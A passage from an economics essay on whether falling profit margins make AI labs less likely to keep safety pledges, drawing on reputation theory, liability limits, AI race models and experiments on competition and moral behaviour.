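Larch, the invented lab from earlier, has premiums of $4 billion a year to lose. With the same discount rate and chance of detection as before, its expected loss from cheating is $8 billion, so it would keep the $5 billion promise even though it has no operating profit.

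In Klein and Leffler's model, firms normally make no overall profit but still have a lot to lose. High premiums attract competitors, who cannot win customers by cutting prices because buyers take a low price as a sign of poor quality. Firms instead compete by spending on advertising, shop fittings and the like, until the premium yields only a normal return on that spending. These investments lose their value if customers leave, so they work like a deposit that the firm forfeits by cheating. The cost of training an AI model is similar. A long computing contract can have the same effect, but only if the lab would struggle to resell the capacity, and during a shortage it probably wouldn't.

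Heavy fixed spending does not necessarily weaken a promise. In *Reputation and Product Quality*, Rogerson (1983) found that higher fixed costs can lead to higher quality when buyers judge products imperfectly.

The comparison with a deposit has a limit, though. Larch cannot recover the money it spent on its current model, but it has not yet paid for the next one. If its customers left, it could cancel that research, close down and escape its operating losses. A lab that expected to lose money forever would have nothing to protect. For a lab like Larch, the stake is the profit its owners expect to make eventually, so its promises would become less credible if the owners stopped expecting it.

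### Promises to delay

The examples so far assume that cheating saves a company a fixed sum, which suits pledges about testing and security. But when a company pledges to delay a model, a thin premium lowers both the gain from breaking the promise and the penalty for breaking it.

These two effects can cancel exactly. Suppose a lab has a 20 percent chance of being caught if it breaks its pledge, and half its customers would then leave for good. Breaking the pledge would lose it 10 percent of its customers on average. If keeping the pledge would permanently lose it only 5 percent, the lab would make more profit by waiting, but if that loss would be 15 percent, it would make more by releasing the model. This is true whether the lab earns 85 cents or 17 cents on each dollar of sales.

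So for the pledges that matter most, the reputation argument gives little support to the claim that thin margins are the problem. The lab's incentive to keep its promise depends on how many customers a rival would gain during the delay, compared with how many would leave over a broken promise. The margin matters again if the delay also has a large fixed cost, or if the lab might run out of cash before the delay ends.

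### Owners who want to behave well

Klein and Leffler assume that managers don't value honesty for its own sake. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, assumes that owners do value ethical conduct but spend less on it when their income falls, as people do with most things they like. In one of his examples, a firm hires children and cuts its prices. Its competitors then earn less and become less willing to pay for adult workers. The most exposed competitors may go out of business if they refuse to hire children too.

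Shleifer argues that public pressure works better on companies with money to spare. Protesters can persuade Nike, which earns extra profit from its brand, to stop using child labor, but a subcontractor without such profits may not be able to afford to stop. By the same logic, an AI lab whose leaders sincerely want to test carefully would test less after a price war cut its profits.

Shleifer still expects competition to improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer and so more willing to pay for good behavior. But that improvement would not undo any irreversible harm that happened first.

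In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) dispute the idea that competition generally erodes ethics. They agree that cutting corners wins a firm more customers in a more competitive market, but each customer is also worth less because the markup is lower. Suppose that dropping a safeguard wins a firm 1,000 customers at a markup of $10 each, for a gain of $10,000. If fiercer competition raises the number to 5,000 but lowers the markup to $2, the total gain is the same, but the gain per customer falls from $10 to $2. An owner who worries about the harm done through each sale then has less reason to put profit first. They prove that under certain conditions the two effects cancel out, so competition doesn't change conduct.

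Their main result requires that firms can change their prices freely, that owners care about harm in proportion to how much they sell, and that the cost of good conduct rises in proportion to sales. OpenAI's monitoring roughly fits the last condition, since its cost grows with the computing it covers. A security team does not, because it costs about the same however much the lab sells, so it takes a larger share of revenue at a lab that has lost sales to competitors.

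The result also fails when a firm has no room left to cut its price. A company with higher standards than its competitors may have higher costs or a less attractive product, so it reaches break-even before they do. It must then lower its standards to survive. If buyers prefer the product made with lower standards, very intense competition pushes every firm toward the conduct of the least ethical one. A single profit-seeking company entering an all-nonprofit industry is enough to start this decline.

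This more precise version of the worry about thin margins applies to a careful lab that has to cover its costs, and less to one whose investors are willing to pay for its caution. Dewatripont and Tirole also find that even intense competition does not remove the influence of employees and investors who care about ethics. If skilled researchers accept lower pay to work for a careful lab, the savings offset part of the cost of caution, even when margins fall.

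### Firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause

A lab may also behave carefully because it fears that victims will sue, but the strength of this incentive depends on the lab's assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, because a court cannot collect more than that. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. Such firms take too many risks and too little care, and in Shavell's model a firm with few enough assets takes no care if it is liable for every accident it causes.

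They also have less reason to buy insurance, since much of the premium would pay for losses they would never have to bear. The problem is smaller when the law holds firms liable only for carelessness, because a firm can then avoid liability entirely by taking proper care. For a frontier model, however, a court would first have to decide what proper care is.

Suppose a lab's model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, or $10 billion a year on average. A lab with $100 billion in assets can't lose more than that in lawsuits, so its expected loss is only $1 billion a year. For a lab with $20 billion in assets, the expected loss is $200 million a year. A safeguard that removed the danger for $500 million a year would be worth buying for the richer lab but not for the poorer one. At $3 billion a year, the safeguard would still cost far less than the average damage it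 prevented, but neither lab would buy it just to avoid lawsuits.

Wealth therefore makes a lab more careful up to a point, but even the richest labs could not pay for the worst disasters. The relevant wealth is what a lab could lose in court, not its profit margin. A lab with thin margins and a lot of investors' cash has more to lose than a profitable lab that pays out everything it earns. A lab's stock market value is a poor measure of this wealth, because much of that value could disappear after a disaster, when victims needed to collect.

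### How well the theory fits AI

The reputation argument is about sellers who cheat their own customers. The worst harms that safety pledges are meant to prevent, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the lab. Customers might disapprove of a lab taking such risks but keep using its model. In that case, a high margin would do little to make the lab keep its promise.

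Evidence from other industries suggests that this is a serious weakness. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied how share prices reacted when British regulators announced penalties against financial firms. British regulators announce the full penalty in a single public statement, so it is easier there to separate the fine from the damage to a firm's reputation. The reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, but there was no such loss when it had harmed other people. In a 2011 version of the study, Armour and colleagues reported that share prices, if anything, rose slightly in those cases.

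Pollution is a closer parallel, since it mostly harms people who are not the company's customers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which leaves little or no loss from damaged reputations. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the result and found the same pattern in newer data. Astvansh and Ramani (2026) provide some contrary evidence, finding that companies with a larger environmental footprint tend to have less valuable brands. But their data are observational, and a company can have a less valuable brand without losing many customers.

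AI customers may have more reason to care than a polluter's customers do. A lab that neglects security might also leak its clients' data, and a business that builds its products on one model would suffer if a scandal forced the lab to withdraw that model. The theory works better for pledges where customers and the public want the same thing. A pledge to secure model weights may be one of these, but a pledge to stop training at a danger threshold probably isn't, because customers get a better model sooner if the lab breaks it.

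Breaches may also go undetected. Outsiders can tell whether a lab published a report, but not easily whether it ran the tests properly, and labs generally judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. Some breaches might be discovered only if they led to a disaster. If dropping a safeguard added 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, and nothing else could reveal the breach, the probability of detection would be only 1 percent. To make a $5 billion promise worth keeping, the lab would then need a yearly premium of $50 billion, almost 75 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Inspections or protection for whistleblowers could therefore do more to make a promise credible than any realistic increase in margins.

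A disaster might also put an AI lab out of business. Klein and Leffler show that reputation stops working when everyone knows which sales will be a firm's last. The firm will cheat on those sales, so buyers won't trust it then, which makes the previous sales effectively the last ones, and so on back to the beginning. An uncertain end is less damaging because the firm usually still has future sales to protect. Nobody knows when an AI disaster might happen, if ever, so reputation can still give a lab some reason to keep its promises. But a disaster that killed a million people would cost the lab no more in lost sales than a much smaller one that also drove it out of business.

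Risks created by other labs weaken the incentive further. Suppose there were a 10 percent chance each year that a competitor's model would cause a disaster and governments would then shut down the whole industry. Even with the same profit margin, the high-premium lab in the earlier example would have less future business to protect, and its expected loss from cheating would fall from $13.6 billion to about $6.1 billion. It would still keep the $5 billion promise, but only narrowly.

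## Models of AI races: what profit does to the speed of development

Reputation gives a lab little reason to delay an AI model, because what it loses by waiting depends mainly on what its rivals do in the meantime. Researchers have studied this with race models, in which each lab chooses how fast or how carefully to develop AI, taking the others' choices into account. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no lab can gain by changing only its own.

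In most of these models, a price war that cut every lab's profit by the same proportion would not change the speed of the race, because speed depends on how much a lab earns by leading relative to what it earns by following. Low profits can still matter if followers' profits fall by a larger proportion than the leader's, or if labs have fixed costs. The models were built to answer other questions, so most of the conclusions about profit margins are inferences from their equations.

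### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early, simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

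Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", but it can stand for any reason to prefer winning over losing. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each team chooses

safety = μ ÷ (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams and μ is the range of abilities. When μ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

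The formula balances two effects of a small cut in safety. The cut improves the team's chance of winning, which is worth safety × e ÷ μ for each unit of safety given up. It also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the two effects are equal, so a larger gap between winning and losing makes every team less careful.

The model has no prices, but money can stand in for its payoffs. Suppose three labs are racing, μ is 1, and a disaster would leave every lab with nothing. The table gives invented profits in billions of dollars.

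| Case | Winner's profit | Each loser's profit | e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40 | 0.60 | 44% |
| All profits halve | 50 | 20 | 0.60 | 44% |
| Only the winner's profit falls | 70 | 40 | 0.43 | 22% |
| Only the losers' profits fall | 100 | 10 | 0.90 | 63% |

Halving every lab's profits does not change how fast the labs develop AI, because a lab that loses the race still earns 60 percent less than the winner. But if the people who run the labs also fear for their lives, halving profits makes them more careful, because it reduces what they can win without reducing their fear. Cheap competitors make the race safer if they take profit mainly from the leader, and more dangerous if they take it mainly from the labs behind.

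These results depend on a one-time race, in which teams choose their safety levels once and cannot see a rival slow down and respond. In this setting, information about rivals raises the risk. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when the teams learn each other's abilities, because a leader that knows its rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes how a lab that overestimates its rival may neglect safety to catch up, but also how a lab that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk.

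### Two firms that can respond to each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a full-speed race. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, which is slower than full speed. There is no danger unless the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety knowledge can handle. While it is ahead, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

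Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j)

where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. The number α measures how strongly a firm's profit responds to its own progress, and β measures how much its rival's progress hurts it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when both advance. In their numerical examples α is 2 and β is 1. A firm that gains 0.1 in capability then raises its own profit by 22 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent.

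Two patterns of behavior can be equilibria. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are level advance no faster than safety knowledge, and a firm that is slightly ahead may wait for the other to catch up. Which pattern can last depends on how the risk of disaster compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing is impossible. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by this amount, which more than makes up for the risk.
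- Above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. This is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races on, and the risk is now large enough to make that sacrifice worthwhile.

Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but each will do so only if it expects the other to pace too. With g = 0.5, the cutoffs in the example are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the risk is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival never stops racing, the leader's expected profit is 0.3396 times its starting rate. Racing from the beginning gives it 0.3448, so it races. If the rival also paced after catching up, the leader would get about 0.37.

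Suppose competition cuts both firms' profits to a fifth at every level of capability. For Anthropic, this would be like its serving margin falling from 85 to 17 percent on the same revenue. The value of racing falls from 0.3448 to 0.0690 and the value of slowing down from 0.3396 to 0.0679, so racing is still slightly better. Scaling all profits by any other constant factor also leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, because it scales the value of every plan equally, and neither cutoff depends on the level of profit.

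The cutoffs do depend on α, the reward for getting ahead. If customers became less willing to pay extra for a better model and α fell from 2 to 1.6, the cutoffs would drop to 0.3 and 0.8. With the risk still at 0.9, constant racing would no longer be an equilibrium. So a price war that mainly reduced the advantage of having the best model would make restraint easier.

### Fixed bills and impatient investors

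Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost. Labs spend very large sums on staff and computing, and adding a fixed cost to the model makes the level of profit matter. The calculation below extends the model and is not one of its published results.

This example uses the same numbers, but with a constant risk of 0.6 and a discount rate of 3, which Fudenberg and Koh also use. With no fixed bill, pacing together is worth 0.400 to each firm and racing is worth 0.385, so pacing can last. If each firm must also pay a bill equal to half its starting profit, pacing is worth 0.233 and racing 0.246, so pacing breaks down. The bill makes survival less valuable because a disaster that ended the firm would also end its bills, so a firm that keeps little of what it earns has less to lose.

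This gives some support to the worry about weak finances, although it concerns the operating margin, not the serving margin. By this reasoning, OpenAI has more reason to gamble than Anthropic because its costs far exceed its revenue. But the effect arises only if owners ignore the harm a disaster would do to them beyond the loss of the company, and many lab leaders say they worry about that harm.

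Impatience can have a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms with a higher discount rate are harder to keep at a safe pace if the risk grows as capabilities get further ahead of safety. The danger from racing comes later than the profits, so an impatient firm gives it less weight. A lab whose investors want money soon might therefore race even with healthy margins.

### Secret progress

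Pacing also depends on what firms can see of each other's progress. Firms can sustain it if each keeps to the safe pace until the other speeds up, and then races forever. But a lab's most advanced models may exist for months before the public sees them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that cheats can race throughout the lag and build a lead before its rival notices.

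With the earlier numbers and a constant risk of 0.9, pacing can last only if the rival discovers the cheating before the cheating firm's lead exceeds about 0.3 units of capability. A lead of that size would raise the cheating firm's profit by more than 80 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could help rivals detect cheating sooner. Information reduces danger in this model, unlike in the earlier one, because firms can punish a rival for speeding up. In the earlier model, teams choose only once and can use information only to judge how many corners to cut.

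*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about whether fear of disaster can restrain labs. In that model, a catastrophe harms a lab equally whether the lab or its rival causes it. The harm therefore cancels out when the lab decides whether to deploy first, and even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe does not slow the race. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different answer because, in their model, a leader that pauses lowers the risk. Which assumption is better depends on how close the rivals are, because waiting reduces the danger much more when a lab has a clear lead than when it has several equals.

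### Three labs competing for a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest is used to serve customers.

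A lab's payoff is the chance that no lab causes a disaster, times a discount for arriving later, times the lab's expected value at the end. Every surviving lab is worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5, but arriving first does not guarantee a win.

In Gan's model, racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized the labs' combined payoff, it would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 percent. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the racing figures would match a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the figures for the common rule are the model's own results. That rule is extreme, allowing just 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research. If the rule could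 delay the labs by at most a year, the takeoff period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

Gan summarizes each lab's incentive as a hurdle, the reduction in risk that would persuade it to accept one more month of delay:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)Π ÷ (Π + NB)

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, and κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. The first term reflects the loss from receiving money later, multiplied by N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second term is the gain from taking the prize from another lab.

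With N = 3, r = 0.0025 and κ = 0.075, the first term is 0.75 percent. If the prize is worth three times B, the second term is 0.075 × 2 × 3 ÷ 6, or 7.5 percent. The hurdle is therefore about 8.3 percent a month. These percentages refer to cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of disaster. A lab will wait another month only if waiting lowers that sum by at least 0.083, whereas a common rule requires a reduction of only 0.0025.

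### What a fall in profits does to the hurdle

The next table applies the formula to different changes in profit, starting from B = 1. The speed and risk results come from Gan's calculations for the same hurdles. Gan varies the size of the prize, not profit margins, so reading the rows as the effects of a price war is an inference.

| Case | Prize Π | Ordinary value B | Hurdle per month | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
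|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 1 | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Both halve | 1.5 | 0.5 | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize falls by two-thirds | 1 | 1 | 4.5% | 29 months | 49% |
| Ordinary value falls by two-thirds | 3 | 0.33 | 12.0% | 15 months | 81% |
| No prize | 0 | 1 | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |

Reducing Π and B equally again makes no difference. If only the leader's premium shrinks, the race slows by almost a year. If ordinary business becomes less profitable but the leader's premium stays the same, labs race faster because the premium is now a larger share of their potential profit.

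The price cuts of 2026 look somewhat more like this last kind of squeeze, since they were deepest for small and mid-range models. If that pattern lasted, thin margins on ordinary models would make leadership relatively more attractive. The comparison is loose because Π and B are what labs expect to be worth after the takeoff period, and today's prices may be a poor guide to that. Open-weight developers might also catch up with the best models, which would shrink the prize itself.

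Gan's model leaves out the revenue labs earn from customers during the race, so a lab in the model loses no revenue when it moves computing power from customers to research. A real lab does, and it loses more when each chip earns a high margin. A fall in serving margins would reduce this loss, which is another reason it might speed up the race. But labs also need revenue to pay for research, so the overall effect is unclear.

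A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), models a lab without rivals and estimates how much customers would lose if it were cautious. In one plan, the lab first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development. Customers lose all of the value of its services over the first two years, and 13 percent over five years. A lab with plenty of cash might survive that, but one that depended on its sales to pay for computing could not.

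### When only one lab slows down

If one of Gan's three labs adopts the common rule's research share by itself, its rivals slow down too, rather than speeding up to take advantage. They cut the share of their computing power spent on research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is only 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound every lab.

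Profits affect how rivals react to one lab's restraint. With three labs, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is more than three times B, and speed up if it is less. A fall in the leader's premium could therefore slow the whole race but make one lab's small act of restraint less effective.

Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge by all the labs to slow down would collapse, since each would gain by speeding up again. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can sometimes pace themselves without outside enforcement. The results differ mostly because, in Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole race and so cannot punish a rival that breaks its word. Real labs can respond to a broken pledge, but only if they find out about it in time.

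In Gan's model, pledges to do more safety research work better than pledges to slow down. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The labs would offset part of the benefit by increasing capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, leaving less for customers. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to lower risk without slowing the race.

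The contest for the prize accounts for 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan removes the contest first, but only 39 percent if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger its own research creates. The average is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25 percent instead of 75 percent. So even without a commercial prize, labs that bear only part of the risk would go too fast.

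### Open source in theory and practice

In Gan's model, if every lab published all its findings about capabilities immediately, the labs would choose the same pace as under the common rule. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no prize for speed. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's models, so the lab would have to take into account all the danger it added. This result is surprising because people often blame open-weight models for intensifying competition.

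Real releases are very different from this ideal. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, and it can keep its most useful research private. Foreign rivals can also use whatever domestic labs publish, a possibility Gan's model leaves out. Open-weight releases are even further from the ideal, because a developer can publish a finished model without explaining how it was made. Cheap open-weight rivals can therefore reduce the profits on older models while labs keep racing to build the next one.

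### More labs and fewer resources

In Gan's main calculations, more labs mean a faster race. The hurdle is 5.0 percent with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. The share of computing power used for capability research rises from 11 to 50 to 95 percent, the most the model allows. These results assume that each new lab brings its own computing power.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a model where firms divide a fixed pool of resources. Each firm splits its share between speed and safety as it develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more firms divide the pool, more of it goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According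 to Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

This model is unusual because the amount of money each firm has affects the outcome. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous when it arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. UChicago Harris explains that when there are few competitors, extra resources can make development safer, because firms have room to spend on safety as well as speed. Smaller budgets would therefore delay AGI in either case, but would make it more dangerous if there were few competitors and safer if there were many.

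It is unclear which side of this cutoff the AI industry is on. Some lab leaders warn of catastrophe and keep building, which would fit a market above the cutoff, but they may do so because they trust their own lab more than the others. A lab's resources depend on investors as well as profit, as Anthropic's cash reserves show.

*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors and that additional players reduce recklessness, unlike in some other models. In its model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of risk-taking can last, and all the others match that player. If that is right, a fall in a cautious lab's margins might have little effect on the pace of development, because the pace depends on the most reckless lab.

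Low profits could also reduce the number of labs. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model a contest in which every team pays for its research but only one wins, and find that only the most competitive teams take part. A long price war could have the same effect by driving out labs that cannot raise more money. In the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the remaining labs would then race less hard, but this would do little for safety if the careful labs were the ones that left.

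### Competition over everyday safety

Competition can also make AI products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to one AI model and several firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the price of access. The firms can pay for additional safety training before they compete for customers. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice or insults someone, the firm that deployed it bears the cost.

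In a simple case of the model, a firm aims for a safety level proportional to

√(cost of accidents × sensitivity of profit to costs ÷ price of safety training)

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its competitors. Because its gains are partly their losses, firms spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. With five firms selling fairly similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each aims for about 1.9 times the safety level that would maximize that total.

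Yet competition also lowers profits, which in this model reduces safety. The same five firms each aim for a safety level about 20 percent lower than two firms would. If the profit at stake halved for any other reason, the level would fall by about 29 percent. The race models give a different answer because in them the cost of going slowly is lost profit, which shrinks when profits do, while the cost of safety training stays the same.

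The provider, which corresponds to a frontier lab, may spend too little on safety. Suppose $1 million of safety training would save its customers $3 million in accidents, but the provider could recover only a quarter of those savings through higher fees. It would lose $250,000 by doing the training, so it wouldn't do it, even though the provider and its customers together would gain $2 million. Tsoy finds that a provider with less bargaining power invests less. Cheap open-weight alternatives probably weaken a lab's bargaining position, so the worry about thin margins is plausible in this model.

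Tsoy's results apply to frequent, fairly small accidents that more training can reduce, not to catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for frontier labs. It argues that fierce competition should encourage spending to prevent many kinds of accident, because a safer product is often a better one. But it finds that labs neglect research on rare catastrophes, and it cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

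## Experiments on competition and costly restraint

The race models assume that each lab does whatever serves it best. People are often less selfish than that, so economists also run experiments in which participants can earn real money by harming someone else or taking a risk. On average, competition makes participants behave slightly worse. The few experiments that vary how much participants earn provide little evidence that low profit weakens restraint, though none tests this directly.

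### Markets that harm a third party

The best-known of these experiments, reported in *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), offered people money to let a mouse die. It compared people who decided alone with people who traded. Those deciding alone chose between receiving €10 and saving a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals, and the experimenters bought and cared for those that participants saved. In the simplest market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46 percent took the €10, while 72 percent of the 36 sellers accepted €10 or less at least once. Falk and Szech concluded that trading lowers people's moral standards.

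But the traders had ten rounds in which to give in, while the people deciding alone had only one. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) tested the effects of trading and repetition separately. Participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows the share of each group, about 100 people, who were willing at least once to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less.

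| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% |

The market had no significant effect, but repetition did. The share of people accepting a low price stayed about the same from round to round, so they did not become steadily more selfish. About 40 percent of those who decided alone for ten rounds gave the same answer every time. Of the rest, nine in ten accepted a low price at least once. An AI company faces a similar choice with every new model, so one that keeps its promise most of the time may still break it eventually.

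When Falk and Szech let several buyers and sellers trade at once, the price of a mouse's life fell sharply, which they took as further evidence of moral decline. Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, found a simpler explanation, which was that sellers outnumbered buyers. They put 640 students into markets of ten traders, where each trade split €21.40 between a buyer and a seller. In half the markets, each trade also canceled a donation of the same amount for measles vaccines. When sellers outnumbered buyers, as in the mouse market, prices fell by about 50 cents a round even though trading did no harm, and by about 24 cents a round when trades canceled donations.

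The students' moral concerns affected how often they traded. Nearly every possible trade took place when trading was harmless. When trading canceled donations, 67 percent of possible trades took place in markets with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, compared with 93 percent in markets with extra buyers. Sutter and colleagues suggest that this is because a spare buyer can replace one who refuses to trade, whereas in a balanced market one person's refusal prevents a trade. Similarly, whatever its profit margin, a lab that withholds a model gives up income and may prevent little harm if a rival sells one like it.

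### Pooled results from 45 designs

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked independent research teams to design tests of whether competition affects moral behavior, then ran 45 of the designs online with 18,123 participants. Each design had a competitive and a non-competitive version. About half the designs measured cheating, and most of the rest measured generosity or donations to charity. In one design, participants earned 10 pence for each puzzle they said they had solved. In the competitive version, they also got a 70-pence bonus if they reported more solved puzzles than a randomly chosen opponent.

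Competition made behavior worse by about 0.09 standard deviations on average, a very small effect. A randomly chosen person who competed would have behaved worse than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 52 times in 100. Results varied much more between designs than chance would explain, and the estimates imply that competition would improve behavior in roughly three designs out of ten.

These experiments are mainly about rivalry but do not always isolate its effect. In the puzzle example, competition also raises the reward for lying, because one false answer can earn the bonus as well as the usual 10 pence. Huber and colleagues compared the 35 designs in which people competed for money with the ten in which they did not, and found no clear difference. With so few designs, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

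### A simulated AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired online participants to play rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more points. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But each Unsafe choice raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. For someone who always chose Unsafe, that chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

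The next table shows the average points players would earn in a race of the expected length, nine rounds, if they never changed their choice. The last column shows what the 338 participants in the main analysis chose from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
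| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

With a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player does better by matching the rival's choice, whether that is Safe or Unsafe. This resembles the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back only if it expects the other to. Even when the maximum risk was 90 percent, participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, although two players who always chose Safe would have earned over eight times as much as two who always chose Unsafe.

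Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, which was the comparison they had planned. They added the 10 percent group later, and its members took somewhat more risks. A separate test of participants' willingness to gamble did not predict their choices, but the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in the lead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they warn that the results do not establish causation.

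The experiment also can't show whether rivalry or profit matters more, because every participant had one rival and competed for the same prize. And a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

### Experiments that change what people earn

*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling and Weber, 2013) is the closest test of the claim about thin margins. The experiment used markets with six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders. Sellers could offer a harmful product, which cost nothing to make but took 60 points from a bystander, or a harmless one, which cost 10 points to make. Either was worth 50 points to a buyer. About 45 percent of the products sold were harmless, whereas only the harmful product would have sold if everyone were selfish. The share settled at that level as people gained experience. The harmless product sold for more,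 but by less than its extra production cost, so buyers and sellers shared that cost.

Bartling and Weber then added more sellers. Prices fell and sellers kept less of the gains from trade, yet the harmless product's market share rose slightly. It should have fallen if either extra rivals or thinner margins made sellers less careful. The share may have risen because lower prices left buyers with more money to spend on avoiding harm. An overlapping team successfully replicated the main finding in 2019, according to FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in a database of replications. The finding may not apply equally everywhere, though. In 2015, Bartling, Weber and Yao published an expanded version of the paper under the same title that included markets in China. The harmful product was significantly more common there than in Switzerland, although people in the two countries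 showed similar concern for others when they made decisions outside a market.

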